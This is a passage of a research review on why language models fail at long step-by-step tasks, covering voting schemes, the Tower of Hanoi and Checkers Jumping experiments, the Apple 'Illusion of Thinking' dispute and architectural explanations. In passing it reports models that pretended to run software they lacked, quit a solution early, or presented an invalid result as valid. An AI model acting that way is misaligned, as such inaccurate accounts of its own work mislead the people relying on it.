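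The run needed at least 3.1 million calls. If c is the cost of one call and s is the number of steps, the expected cost is approximately

c × s × k / (2p − 1)

so the cost grows slightly faster than the number of steps. Giving each call more steps eventually costs far more, because a long answer counts as a correct vote only if every step in it is right. If the model errs on 1% of steps, the formulas put the cost at about twice as much with 100 steps per call, and about 17,000 times as much with 1,000. Small models were the economical choice because their error rates were comparable to those of some more advanced reasoning models.

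The model did not have to remember earlier moves, keep its place in the sequence, devise a plan or decide when to stop. It also never saw its own mistakes, because voting removed them before the next call. The experiment shows that GPT-4.1 mini could carry out each step reliably with this help, but not which part of the help made the difference. Cognizant, whose laboratory built the system, describes its focus in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) as "flawless execution of a known plan".

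A preliminary test bears more directly on memory. As the researchers added disks, the model had to read and copy more positions at each step, but its error rate per step barely changed over the range tested.

The method also depends on passing the complete state from one call to the next. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the loss of information at each handoff as a rate h. However good the voting is, a run of L steps can't succeed with probability greater than

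e^(−(L−1)h)

Even if h is only 1 in 100,000, a million-step run would succeed about 0.003% of the time. A list of disk positions records the full state of the puzzle, but a summary of a complicated project could easily leave out something needed later.

In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini break multiplication problems into simpler ones instead of giving it a plan. The system used voting to choose both the breakdowns and the answers. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Voting can therefore help with planning too, at least on short problems.

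### Mistakes that survive a vote

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that voting at each step often doesn't repair a model's failures on a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. It should repair them if Raju and Netrapalli are right that small random errors accumulate on repetitive tasks. In the puzzle, n red and n blue checkers have to change sides on a one-dimensional board by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one another. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé gave the model the strategy and the current board and had it make one move per call.

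The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle. In the last column, the model also worked ahead on difficult steps, a method that Pushkin and Abbé call LEAD.

| Checkers per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

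If the limit depended only on length or load, a model that failed at 15 checkers would not solve 16. Most moves had almost no errors, but a few boards caused errors nearly every time they came up. With 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 got some moves wrong more than half the time, and voting makes errors on such moves more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time and all its wrong answers agree, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of success to 23%.

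Pushkin and Abbé then tested the two parts of a move separately, using OpenAI's o4-mini with 32 votes. The bottleneck was writing down the new board, not choosing the right move. The model's accuracy at writing down the board almost matched its accuracy on the whole step. The typical error was to drop or add one checker in a long row of the same colour. This resembles the counting failures that Dai and Fan found with identical letters. The disks in the Tower of Hanoi have their own numbers, which may be why voting worked so well there. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, a simple change that would test this explanation.

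LEAD keeps the single-step calls but switches method when the answers disagree. The model then predicts eight moves at a time, from the current board and from the previous one, and a program discards any prediction that contradicts moves already made. A vote among the remaining predictions decides the next move. On its hardest move with 15 checkers, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from that move and every time when it started two or three moves earlier. More context helped on such moves, so isolating each step made them harder even though it protected the model from its old text.

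Voting among several parallel answers from a model also did little for the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues found that it did not bring the gains that a larger model did. The answers shared one conversation, including any mistakes in it, so their errors were probably not independent.

### Starting again with a fresh context

Keeping only the recent part of the conversation improved Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the same running-total task. This is good evidence that the older text was harmful, because each new total depends only on the previous total and the dictionary. This result doesn't show whether the length of the text or the mistakes in it caused the harm. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by inserting errors into the record.

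Pushkin and Abbé compared one call per move with a method that let the model make as many moves as it chose before a new call continued from the current board. Both methods limited the length of the context, but one call per move generally did better, so limiting the context was only part of its benefit. GPT-5.2 was an exception on larger puzzles, where restarting at varying positions let it approach difficult moves from easier ones.

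Restarting can also throw away useful work. *LongDS-Bench* reset the code environment (the stored variables and data) once during long analysis tasks and compared later accuracy with runs that had no reset. Resets helped on tasks where the original run had scored below 30% on the later turns, and hurt where it had scored above 70%. That may reflect the quality of the stored state. But chance would produce some of the same pattern, because tasks with unusually high or low scores in one run tend to score closer to their average in another. Grouping the tasks by their scores in a separate run would remove this effect.

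The agents also took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per turn late in a task than early on, so a restart might help simply because the model goes back to taking more steps per turn.

The table matches each intervention to the explanation that a recovery would support and the main confound to rule out.

| Intervention | Explanation that recovery supports | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| A program stores the intermediate values and repeats them | Trouble holding or finding values | Correct values also repair the model's mistakes |
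| A tool does the arithmetic | Calculation slips | The tool also shortens the working, and its inputs may reveal which operation comes next |
| The model repeats each step and a program takes a vote | Random slips | Splitting the task into steps may supply the plan and the state; shared mistakes survive |
| A fresh context continues from the current state | Interference or self-conditioning | A clean handoff also corrects errors, and a restart may renew effort |
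| Every step gets its own call | Something that builds up over a long run | The supplied structure also removes planning, keeping one's place and deciding when to stop |
| The software keeps the model's earlier reasoning | Reliance on notes | Removing the reasoning may break the format the model learned in training |
| The model writes and runs code | Trouble with execution in general | Code removes the memory load, the arithmetic and the long output together; a library function can hide missing knowledge |
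| Agent software adds state, checks and written procedures | No single explanation | Several resources change at once |

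## The Tower of Hanoi dispute as a worked diagnosis

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models fail completely on simple puzzles above a certain size. They took this as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning, while critics blamed the experiment. Much of the argument was about what counts as reasoning, but the experiments on both sides also help explain why a model that solves a puzzle at one size fails at a slightly larger one.

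The dispute centred on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle in Meyerson and colleagues' later million-step run, in which no disk may sit on a smaller one. To free the largest of N disks, the player first has to move the other N − 1 disks to the spare peg. After moving the largest disk, the player has to move those N − 1 disks again to put them on top of it. The smallest number of moves is therefore

M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1 = 2^N − 1

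The shortest solution takes 31 moves for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10. The method is the same at every size, so the puzzle is useful for testing how size affects performance.

### What the Apple researchers found

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocks World and River Crossing. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of lettered blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

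The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 output tokens. For the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to list every move, giving the disk, the peg it left and the peg it reached. A program replayed the list, and the attempt failed if any move was illegal.

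On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and both kinds fell to zero accuracy at larger sizes. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its 8-disk attempts and none at 9 disks. The models' reasoning grew longer with puzzle size, then became shorter near the point of collapse, although most responses were far below the token limit.

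Two other results bear more directly on the cause. When the researchers put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping in the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The models also made their first error earlier in some larger puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning made more than 100 correct moves on 10 disks but made an error before move 50 on 12.

Performance also differed greatly between puzzles. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, which needs only 11 crossings. They made their first mistake in that puzzle as early as the fourth crossing.

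The scores are less precise than 25 attempts would make them. The researchers discarded responses that did not follow the requested format, and the 18.2% score is consistent with 4 successes in 22 attempts. Their 44.1% score on Blocks World doesn't match any whole number of successes in 25 or fewer attempts.

### Output limits

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen had Claude Opus write most of it. Its main objections were that the models ran out of room to write, that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could write a correct program for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi.

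The first version estimated the tokens needed for N disks with a formula that Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, repeated:

T(N) ≈ 5 × (2^N − 1)² + C

Here C is a fixed overhead. The comment concluded that 64,000 tokens were enough for 7 or 8 disks, about where the models collapsed, but that agreement came from two mistakes. Setting the formula equal to 64,000 gives 113 moves, which is enough for 6 disks but not 7. With 100,000 tokens, the limit is 7 disks.

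The second mistake was to square the number of moves, which assumes that the model writes out the whole list again at every move. On that assumption, 10 disks would take more than 5 million tokens. Writing the 1,023 moves once takes about 10,000. Lawsen's revised version assumes a single list at 10 tokens per move, which gives these totals:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
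| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The longest move list that fits within 64,000 tokens is the one for 12 disks. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimated 8 tokens per move and also put the limit at 13 disks. They wrote that this matched the Apple team's failure points, but the models collapsed at 7 to 9 disks. Even with the 10,000 to 20,000 reasoning tokens Khan and colleagues allow for, a 10-disk answer would use less than half the budget.

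Lawsen concedes in his revised version that the collapse comes well before the limit. The Apple researchers then removed all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from their results.

Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as later saying the comment was intended "as obvious satire" and that "I'd messed up" when people took it seriously. The Decoder also reports that Lawsen called it a joke filled with errors. Some readers believed Anthropic had written it, a claim that RCR Wireless corrected in *Anthropic fires back*. Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used the episode to argue that the Apple findings stood. Lawsen's intent doesn't settle whether the objections were correct, because the token estimate was wrong and the point about River Crossing was right.

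### Early stopping

In the revised version, Lawsen argues that models chose to stop early because they judged the answer too long. Some direct evidence comes from a replication on Twitter, in which a model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here" during a Tower of Hanoi solution.

Early stopping produces a list that is correct but unfinished, and the Apple analysis suggests a different kind of failure. At 8 disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and at 10 disks within about the first 100 of 1,023. If those errors were illegal moves, a decision to stop can't explain them. But the analysis doesn't report how many lists were correct up to the point where they ended, so some of the failures may still have been early stops.

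Shorter reasoning isn't clear evidence of giving up either. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles models often skip the intermediate lists and go straight to the final one, which reduces the reasoning tokens while the answer gets longer. Counting reasoning and answer tokens together would show whether the total fell.

Khan and colleagues compare a model that shortens its reasoning to a person who sees that a task is hopeless and stops trying. This explanation is plausible and testable. *Lost in Context* (2026) uses Tower of Hanoi prompts to measure signs of "context anxiety", its term for changes in a model's behaviour under the stress of long contexts.

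### Puzzles with no solution

The River Crossing objection is that some of the puzzles had no solution. The puzzle has a solution for up to three pairs with a two-person boat, up to five pairs with a three-person boat, and any number of pairs with a boat for four or more. The first version of the Apple paper included puzzles with six or more pairs, and its main text gave a boat size of three for every puzzle with more than three pairs. A model that correctly answered that such a puzzle was impossible would have scored zero.

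The researchers may have switched to a larger boat at those sizes without saying so. Readers discussing the LessWrong essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* noticed that the appendix to the paper's first version mentioned a boat for three only for up to five pairs.

The latest version of *The Illusion of Thinking* keeps only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It says that a boat for four changes the structure of the puzzle, but doesn't concede that any earlier puzzle was unsolvable. The version in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings still uses a boat for three in the larger puzzles. The researchers point out that most models had already failed at three pairs. That puzzle is solvable, so those failures can't be explained by impossible puzzles.

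In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the river-crossing test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and ten attempts at each. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take about 200 crossings. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. Nobody is separated from their agent, so the model needs no search and little memory. With five pairs and a boat for three, there are few solutions, and one poor choice can rule them all out. The difficulty in River Crossing comes mainly from finding a plan. The Apple researchers suggest that the training data may have contained few large versions of this puzzle, which would be a gap in knowledge.

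Lawsen found a smaller mismatch in Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the scoring accepted any valid one, which is much easier to find. The latest version of the Apple paper prints that prompt without the word "minimum".

### Writing a program instead of a list

Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. The program is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks. This is good evidence that the models know the method, but it doesn't show that they could carry out the 32,767 moves themselves.

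The models already knew the algorithm, which helps explain why supplying it made no difference on the Tower of Hanoi. Failures at 8 disks must therefore come from errors in carrying it out or from a decision not to. The recursive algorithm in the Apple prompt is also hard to follow by hand, because the model has to keep its place in subproblems nested up to N levels deep for N disks. The rule that Meyerson and colleagues supplied requires only the current positions and the previous move.

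The Checkers Jumping result is weaker evidence. The prompt's pseudocode for that puzzle tries each legal move in turn and backs up after a dead end. The Apple researchers cite the lack of improvement as evidence that models can't follow prescribed steps, but the model still had to search for the right moves. Pushkin and Abbé supplied the winning strategy, which makes their version a better test of execution.

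Khan and colleagues make a broader objection, arguing that the models failed because the experiment gave them no way to run code. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve River Crossing with five pairs and a boat that holds three, and in some attempts it declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, both o4-mini and GPT-4o solved the puzzles with two to five pairs, usually by writing a program that searched all the possibilities.

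With 20 pairs and a boat for four, GPT-4o ran a faulty plan and presented the invalid result. o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it caught the mistake in its own simulation and switched to moving people in pairs. This comparison uses a few saved conversations, so it can't show how often either model would succeed.

The Apple researchers reply that they wanted to measure what models can do without help, as a mathematics teacher might forbid software in an exam. As is usual with code tests, the results confirm that the models could specify a method but do not show why they failed without tools.

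### Letting software keep track of the disks

The required answer listed moves without the resulting positions, so a model has to find the latest move that mentions a disk to know where that disk is. Because the smallest disk moves 128 times in an 8-disk solution, many outdated entries could interfere with the current one, as they do when a list repeatedly gives new values to the same keys.

Su and colleagues removed this burden by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without reasoning, a command that moved one disk. The software blocked illegal moves and showed the new positions after each legal one. The models still failed, and at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They often returned to earlier positions. With 8 disks, about 40% of the time they repeated a sequence of moves they had already made.

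The result is evidence that losing track of the disks was not these models' only problem. It doesn't rule out every memory explanation, because the full history of moves stayed in the context and a model may have copied its own earlier loops. The models also had to plan the moves themselves, so the test combined planning with execution. Su and colleagues tested each model only once per puzzle size, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

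Dellibarda Varela and colleagues avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the current positions. The model still failed consistently at about 8 disks, which they take as evidence that output length is not the only limit.

With only ten attempts at each size, the failures could simply come from occasional slips. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and an average of one slip every 190 moves would produce that rate over 255 moves. Starting from the middle of a solution may also make planning harder, because the model has to work out which part of the method it has reached.

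In another version, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves, and they began to struggle at 4 disks. Most of these attempts contained no illegal moves, but the copies kept exchanging moves without reaching the goal. That looks like a planning failure, since neither copy ran out of tokens or lost track of the rules.

Meyerson and colleagues' system also received the current positions at each step, yet it solved 20 disks. Its other aids were the supplied rule, fresh contexts and voting. Adding these one at a time to Su and colleagues' interface would show which of them prevents the collapse.

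### Small errors and the first wrong move

Khan and colleagues criticise the Apple paper for not comparing its results with the horizon formula, which gives the success rate expected from a constant error rate. DeepSeek-R1's scores allow a rough comparison. Its 18.2% success rate on 8 disks, which take 255 moves, implies about one error every 150 moves. At that rate, the model would solve 9 disks, which take 511 moves, about 3% of the time, and 25 attempts would all fail about 43% of the time. The drop from 18.2% to zero could therefore happen without a new kind of failure at 9 disks.

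At the same rate, half of all first errors would come before about move 104 in a long puzzle, close to the 100 moves that the Apple researchers report for 10 disks. The match is loose because their figure is not for DeepSeek-R1 alone and their program checks only whether each move is legal. A model can make a wrong but legal move and continue for some time before breaking a rule, so its first mistake may come earlier than the recorded one.

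The errors at 12 disks are harder to explain with a constant error rate. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins by moving the top 10 disks to the target peg, so its first 1,023 moves are exactly the solution for 10 disks. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed that solution, it failed before move 50 on moves it had made correctly with 10 disks. If the figures reflect nearly all of the 25 attempts, chance alone would rarely halve the position of the first error. Zhao similarly found that the same early steps in chains of arithmetic were harder in a longer problem. The larger number of disks may have changed how the model planned or how much effort it made.

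The Apple researchers tested whether random choice of tokens caused the collapse. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, which removes that randomness, and it collapsed at 8 disks instead of 9. This doesn't rule out an accumulation of small errors, because the most likely token can also be wrong. Each number of disks also has only one standard puzzle, so repeated attempts at temperature 0 should give nearly the same answer, which makes the result at each size close to a single trial.

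Raju and Netrapalli ran a more useful test, keeping the number of disks at 10 and asking for only the first c moves. They shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the curve fitted their model of accumulating noise. Because the number of disks was constant, a limit on how many disks a model can track does not explain the decline. But the list of old moves grew with c, so interference from old positions remains a possible explanation.

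### How newer models do

The 2025 models in the Apple study failed at Checkers Jumping with four checkers a side, which takes 24 moves. In Pushkin and Abbé's 2026 experiments, GPT-5.2 solved it with 16 a side. The strategy in the prompt and the separate calls account for some of that improvement, so it can't all be credited to a better model. But the results show that the failure at 24 moves was not a fixed limit of language models.

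Limited output space is also less of an obstacle than it was. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, which tested nine kinds of puzzle including the Tower of Hanoi, lists a context window of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5 Pro and 1,048,576 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. A 15-disk solution at 10 tokens per move would fit in either. A model's maximum response length can be much shorter than its context window, so experimenters still need to report it.

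### The verdict, test by test

| Possible cause | What the dispute established | Run that would decide the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Missing procedure | Unlikely for the Tower of Hanoi, since models can write the program; open for River Crossing | Supply a winning strategy for each puzzle, then test small cases |
| Output limit | Ruled out as the main cause up to 10 disks | Report the output cap and whether each response reached it |
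| Early stopping | Happened in some responses; its share of failures is unknown | Count lists that are correct but unfinished |
| Unsolvable puzzles | Could affect only River Crossing with six or more pairs | Run a solver on every puzzle before testing models |
| Poor planning | Likely in River Crossing and when models moved one disk at a time | Repeat the interface test with a rule for choosing each move |
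| Constant error rate | Fits DeepSeek-R1's drop between 8 and 9 disks; doesn't fit the earlier errors at 12 | Run several hundred attempts per size and record the first wrong move |
| Errors that lead to more errors | Not tested separately | Start from the same positions with a correct or a faulty history |
| Capacity limit | Not established; the disks, moves and length of the list grew together | Compare the same moves with and without written positions |

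One experiment could address the last row and also explain the early errors at 12 disks. The experimenter would ask a model for the first 200 moves of the 10-disk and 12-disk puzzles, which are the same in both. In half of the runs, the model would list only the moves, and in the other half it would also write the positions of all the disks after each move. Even at 50 tokens per move, the longer answers would take only about 10,000 tokens.

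If the model did worse with 12 disks in both formats, the size of the puzzle itself would be affecting its early moves. If writing the positions removed most of the errors, the model probably had trouble storing or retrieving the current state. If neither change mattered, a constant rate of slips would be the simplest explanation. To separate storage problems from retrieval problems, the experimenter could have a program write the positions and compare runs that show only the latest ones with runs that keep the whole history.

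## When a failure can be blamed on the architecture

Some researchers go beyond blaming a model's limited working memory and blame the design of the transformer itself. Patil and colleagues attribute the collapse on long sums of products to "a hard architectural constraint". Agarwal and colleagues argue that training data can't explain the failures of their ten models because the models failed in similar ways. Better training can fix a failure that training caused, but an architectural limit calls for a different design or a workaround, such as having the model write out its steps.

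### Three claims of different strength

The claim that a model fails at a task is about one set of weights. Repeated runs with a clear prompt and enough output space are sufficient to support it.

The claim "models trained this way fail" covers every model that a training method produces. To support it, an experimenter has to train several networks from different random starting weights, at more than one size and with varying amounts of data, because a single run can get stuck by chance.

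The claim that no transformer of a given kind can succeed covers every possible setting of the weights, including settings no training method has found. Failed experiments can't prove it, because each one tests only the weights it produced. It needs a mathematical proof, and a single successful transformer of the same kind would refute it.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) similarly distinguishes what an architecture can represent, which doesn't depend on training, from what finite trained models achieve. It concludes that practical transformers achieve far less than the architecture theoretically allows. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) gives a small example of this gap. It proves that a shallow transformer fails to learn a simple recognition task, for at least one target symbol, if training updates the attention weights once and then trains the output layer.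 The same network succeeds if training also adjusts the output layer before that update. Testing only the first training procedure would have made the architecture look incapable of the task.

### Similar failures in different models

People usually argue for an architectural limit by pointing to models that differ in size and maker but fail in similar ways. In the algebra study, models with 8 billion and 235 billion weights collapsed at the same number of products. *Unable to Forget* found the same kind of decline in models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion weights. Dai and Fan report that the median counting capacity rose only 1.6-fold across release years, while the median context window grew about 80-fold. The argument is that if more weights and newer training don't remove a failure, its cause must be something all the models share.

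But the models share more than an architecture. Most of them learned to predict the next token from overlapping collections of text. Within one study, the models also get the same prompts and scoring, and often the same output limit. Any of these could make different models fail at the same point.

The most uniform failure in Agarwal and colleagues' benchmark was on eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. Each of the ten models gave up on at least 27 of 30 problems, and many pretended to run software they did not have. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from training text in which people solve problems by writing programs. But elsewhere they say that the similarity of failures across models rules out explanations based on training data.

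Differences between models are easier to interpret, because a shared architecture can't explain them. On 5×5 determinants, the ten models scored from 0% (GPT-4o) to 100% (o1), and Agarwal and colleagues list both as dense transformers, which use all their weights in every pass. o1's perfect score shows that a transformer can calculate determinants of this size by writing out its steps. An architectural limit could still exist at larger sizes, but it can't be why GPT-4o failed at this one. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, larger models also kept accurate running totals for longer, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on that task.

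Patil and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their other tests. Claude 3.5 Haiku did better than DeepSeek V3 on nested brackets, and they think differences in training data or instruction are more plausible causes than architecture. When summing one repeated number, Claude 3.5 Haiku was right for up to 300 repetitions because it multiplied instead of adding, while Llama 3 8B failed from 25 repetitions on. They blame the architecture only for the test that all seven models failed, although shared training or the test itself could also explain that result.

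Whether size helps also depends on the test. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) measured two kinds of interference. The number of weights explained 49% of the variation in how well models recalled an original value despite later updates, but only 6% of the variation in how well they reported the latest value despite earlier ones. The second result agrees with *Unable to Forget*. It weakens the case for adding weights as a fix, but it doesn't show whether the architecture or the training is at fault, since training may have given every model in such a comparison the same weakness.

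### Does attention spread too thinly?

A stronger case for an architectural limit would identify the part of the transformer that causes it. Gong and Zhang (2024) proposed in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* that the limit comes from how attention divides its weight.

An attention head gives every earlier position a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of what those positions contain. Other positions therefore take weight away from the one that matters. If K other positions each score Δ lower than the target, the target's weight is

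1 / (1 + K × e^(−Δ))

With a gap of Δ = 5, the target gets 87% of the weight when it has 23 competitors and 13% when it has 1,000. To keep 99% of the weight on the target, the network needs a gap of about 7.7 in the first case and 11.5 in the second. The required gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of competitors, so a network that learns a larger gap can keep the weight from spreading.

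Gong and Zhang tested the idea by training 50 very small transformers on the n-back task for each n. Each network had one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward part. During training, attention gradually concentrated on the letter n places back, and the networks were more accurate at positions where that letter received more attention. As n rose, accuracy fell and attention became more spread out, as measured by its entropy, −Σ A log A, over all attention weights A.

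These are correlations, and the larger networks in the same study weaken the conclusion. Most networks with two layers or additional heads scored above 95% at every n. Gong and Zhang interpreted the remaining slight declines as a sign that the limit is inherent to transformers, but a few errors by small networks trained on 800 sequences are weak evidence for that. They also warn against direct comparisons with large pretrained models. Patil and colleagues cite this study as a formal demonstration that attention limits working memory, but Gong and Zhang leave a formal proof to future work.

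Gong later tested the proposal on the 15 pretrained models in the n-back study described earlier. When a model missed a real match, its most important heads had usually found the right letter, giving the target's line at least as much attention as either neighbouring line in 84% to 93% of misses for n from 2 to 4. This measure ignores attention to the rest of the text, so by itself it can't rule out that attention was spread thinly. Gong therefore also changed how concentrated the attention was. When all heads were changed at once, a more even spread worked best in 19 of 30 cases and a more concentrated one in only 2.

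Wrong "match" answers on lures followed a different pattern. In more than 90% of them, the heads attended more to a neighbouring line, usually the lure's, than to the target. Gong considers this normal for heads that search for a repeated letter, and attributes the error to the later steps that should have checked the distance. Others might call it attending to the wrong item, but under either description the attention was not spread too thinly.

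As described earlier, the models did better when Gong blurred the identity of the other letters. With this intervention, the biggest model, Qwen2.5-14B, did better at 3-back (d′ of 3.38) than it normally did at 2-back (2.42). Removing an equally large random part of the activations had no such effect. The intervention requires knowing which letter is the target, so it can't serve as a fix, and it also gives the model indirect information about where to look. The result is good evidence that the other letters cause the errors, but weaker evidence about exactly where in the network they do so.

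### A limit of one layer

Gong also identifies a limit that the architecture does impose. A single attention layer produces a weighted average, and if the weights are fixed, no linear calculation on that average can reveal whether two letters are the same. A one-layer network therefore has to detect a match indirectly, through changes in its attention weights. With two layers, the first can copy the letter from n places back to the current position, and the second can compare the two letters directly.

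The sensitivity of Gong's trained one-layer network fell from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back. Trained two-layer networks with suitable position signals showed no such decline and stayed at 4.5 or higher. An architectural claim needs this combination of an argument about the design, a trained network that shows the limit and a small change that removes it. But the pretrained models had between 6 and 48 layers, so this one-layer limit can't explain their failures.

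A state-space model trained in the same study also performed worse as n grew. This kind of network carries a fixed-size block of numbers through the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens, so a decline with load is not unique to networks that use attention.

### No dedicated store for intermediate values

Patil and colleagues add that a transformer has no registers, the slots in which a processor keeps intermediate values. That is correct, but the activations of earlier tokens still store information, and this store grows as the text gets longer.

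Networks with a dedicated memory store have a stricter capacity limit. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) report that with 32,000 tokens of text, one attention layer keeps at least 128 megabytes in memory, while one of their recurrent layers keeps a fixed block of about 1 megabyte. They note that the fixed size makes copying and recall difficult for recurrent networks. A network with an explicit state can still fail to keep track of things. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) reports that state-space models fail on state-tracking tasks much as transformers do, and that some of them could represent a solution but had trouble learning it.

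In their survey, Yuan and colleagues give the broader theoretical case for architectural barriers. Besides the depth barrier, which written steps remove, they describe the difficulty of learning rules with sharp thresholds, such as when to carry a digit. They say transformers share this difficulty with other neural networks that learn from examples, so it is no reason to blame the transformer design in particular.

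### A different training signal for multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, kept the network the same and changed how they trained it. The task was to multiply two four-digit numbers and write only the answer. They trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer from scratch on 80,800 examples. There are about 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so a network couldn't succeed on new ones by memorising the training examples.

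The table shows the results.

| Training method | Network | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on questions and answers | 2 layers, 4 heads | About 1% |
| Ordinary training on questions and answers | 12 layers, 8 heads | About 1% |
| Written steps at first, gradually removed | 2 layers, 4 heads | 100% |
| Questions and answers, plus a signal for the running sum | 2 layers, 4 heads | 99% |

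In the third method, implicit chain of thought, the training examples included the written working at first. After each round of training, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer remained. The network then multiplied without writing any steps.

The running-sum signal is based on the arithmetic of long multiplication. If the digits of the two numbers, starting from the right, are a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …, the running sum for answer digit k is

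sum(k) = (all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from digit k − 1

Each answer digit is the last digit of its running sum, and the remaining digits are the next carry. In 8,331 × 5,015, for example, the first two running sums are 5 and 16, so the carry into the third digit is 1. The third running sum is 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 + 1 = 19, which gives the digit 9 and a new carry of 1. The product is 41,779,965, whose third digit from the right is 9.

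Each answer digit thus depends on many pairs of digits, some far apart in the text. The network trained by the third method handled this in two stages. In its first layer, each head attended to just one digit from each number and stored information about their product in the activations at that token. When the network later produced an answer digit, heads in the second layer attended to the tokens that held the products it needed. Bai and colleagues call this caching and retrieving. It shows that a transformer can store several intermediate values even though it has no registers.

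The ordinarily trained network never developed this structure. It quickly learned the first two answer digits and the last one, and later the third, all of which are comparatively easy. Training then stalled with about 81% of individual digits correct, and the network never learned the middle ones, even though they were the only remaining source of error. Bai and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, a setting of the weights that no small adjustment improves.

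To help the network past this point, they added a second objective to the ordinary one. A simple linear output, attached to two heads in the second layer, had to predict the running sum at every answer digit, and training penalised its errors:

total error = error in the answer's tokens + λ × average squared error in the running sums

Here λ sets the strength of the second signal. The network then learned the middle digits as well.

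This experiment refutes the claim that a two-layer transformer can't multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. It also weakens the argument that a failure must be architectural if larger networks share it, because this failure persisted when the network grew from 2 to 12 layers, yet training caused it. Much larger networks may get past the obstacle, since Bai and colleagues cite an earlier model with 2 billion weights that reached 95% accuracy after fine-tuning. Their remedy is specific to multiplication, because they had to know which intermediate value to teach. The result also covers only one length, so it doesn't show that the network learned a method that works for longer numbers.

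### Longer numbers

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) disputes Bai and colleagues' diagnosis. Wei accepts that transformers have enough capacity to multiply numbers of a fixed length, but argues that long-range dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line and isn't part of multiplication itself. In a two-dimensional grid that holds the product of every pair of bits, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells.

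Wei trained a network with 321 parameters to update such a grid one step at a time, using only the 3×3 neighbourhood around each cell. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, it multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without an error in the test. Small transformers trained on the same grids predicted single steps perfectly but scored 0% when they had to continue from their own previous steps on longer numbers. Mamba, a state-space model, failed in the same way. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention weights that change with the size of the grid.

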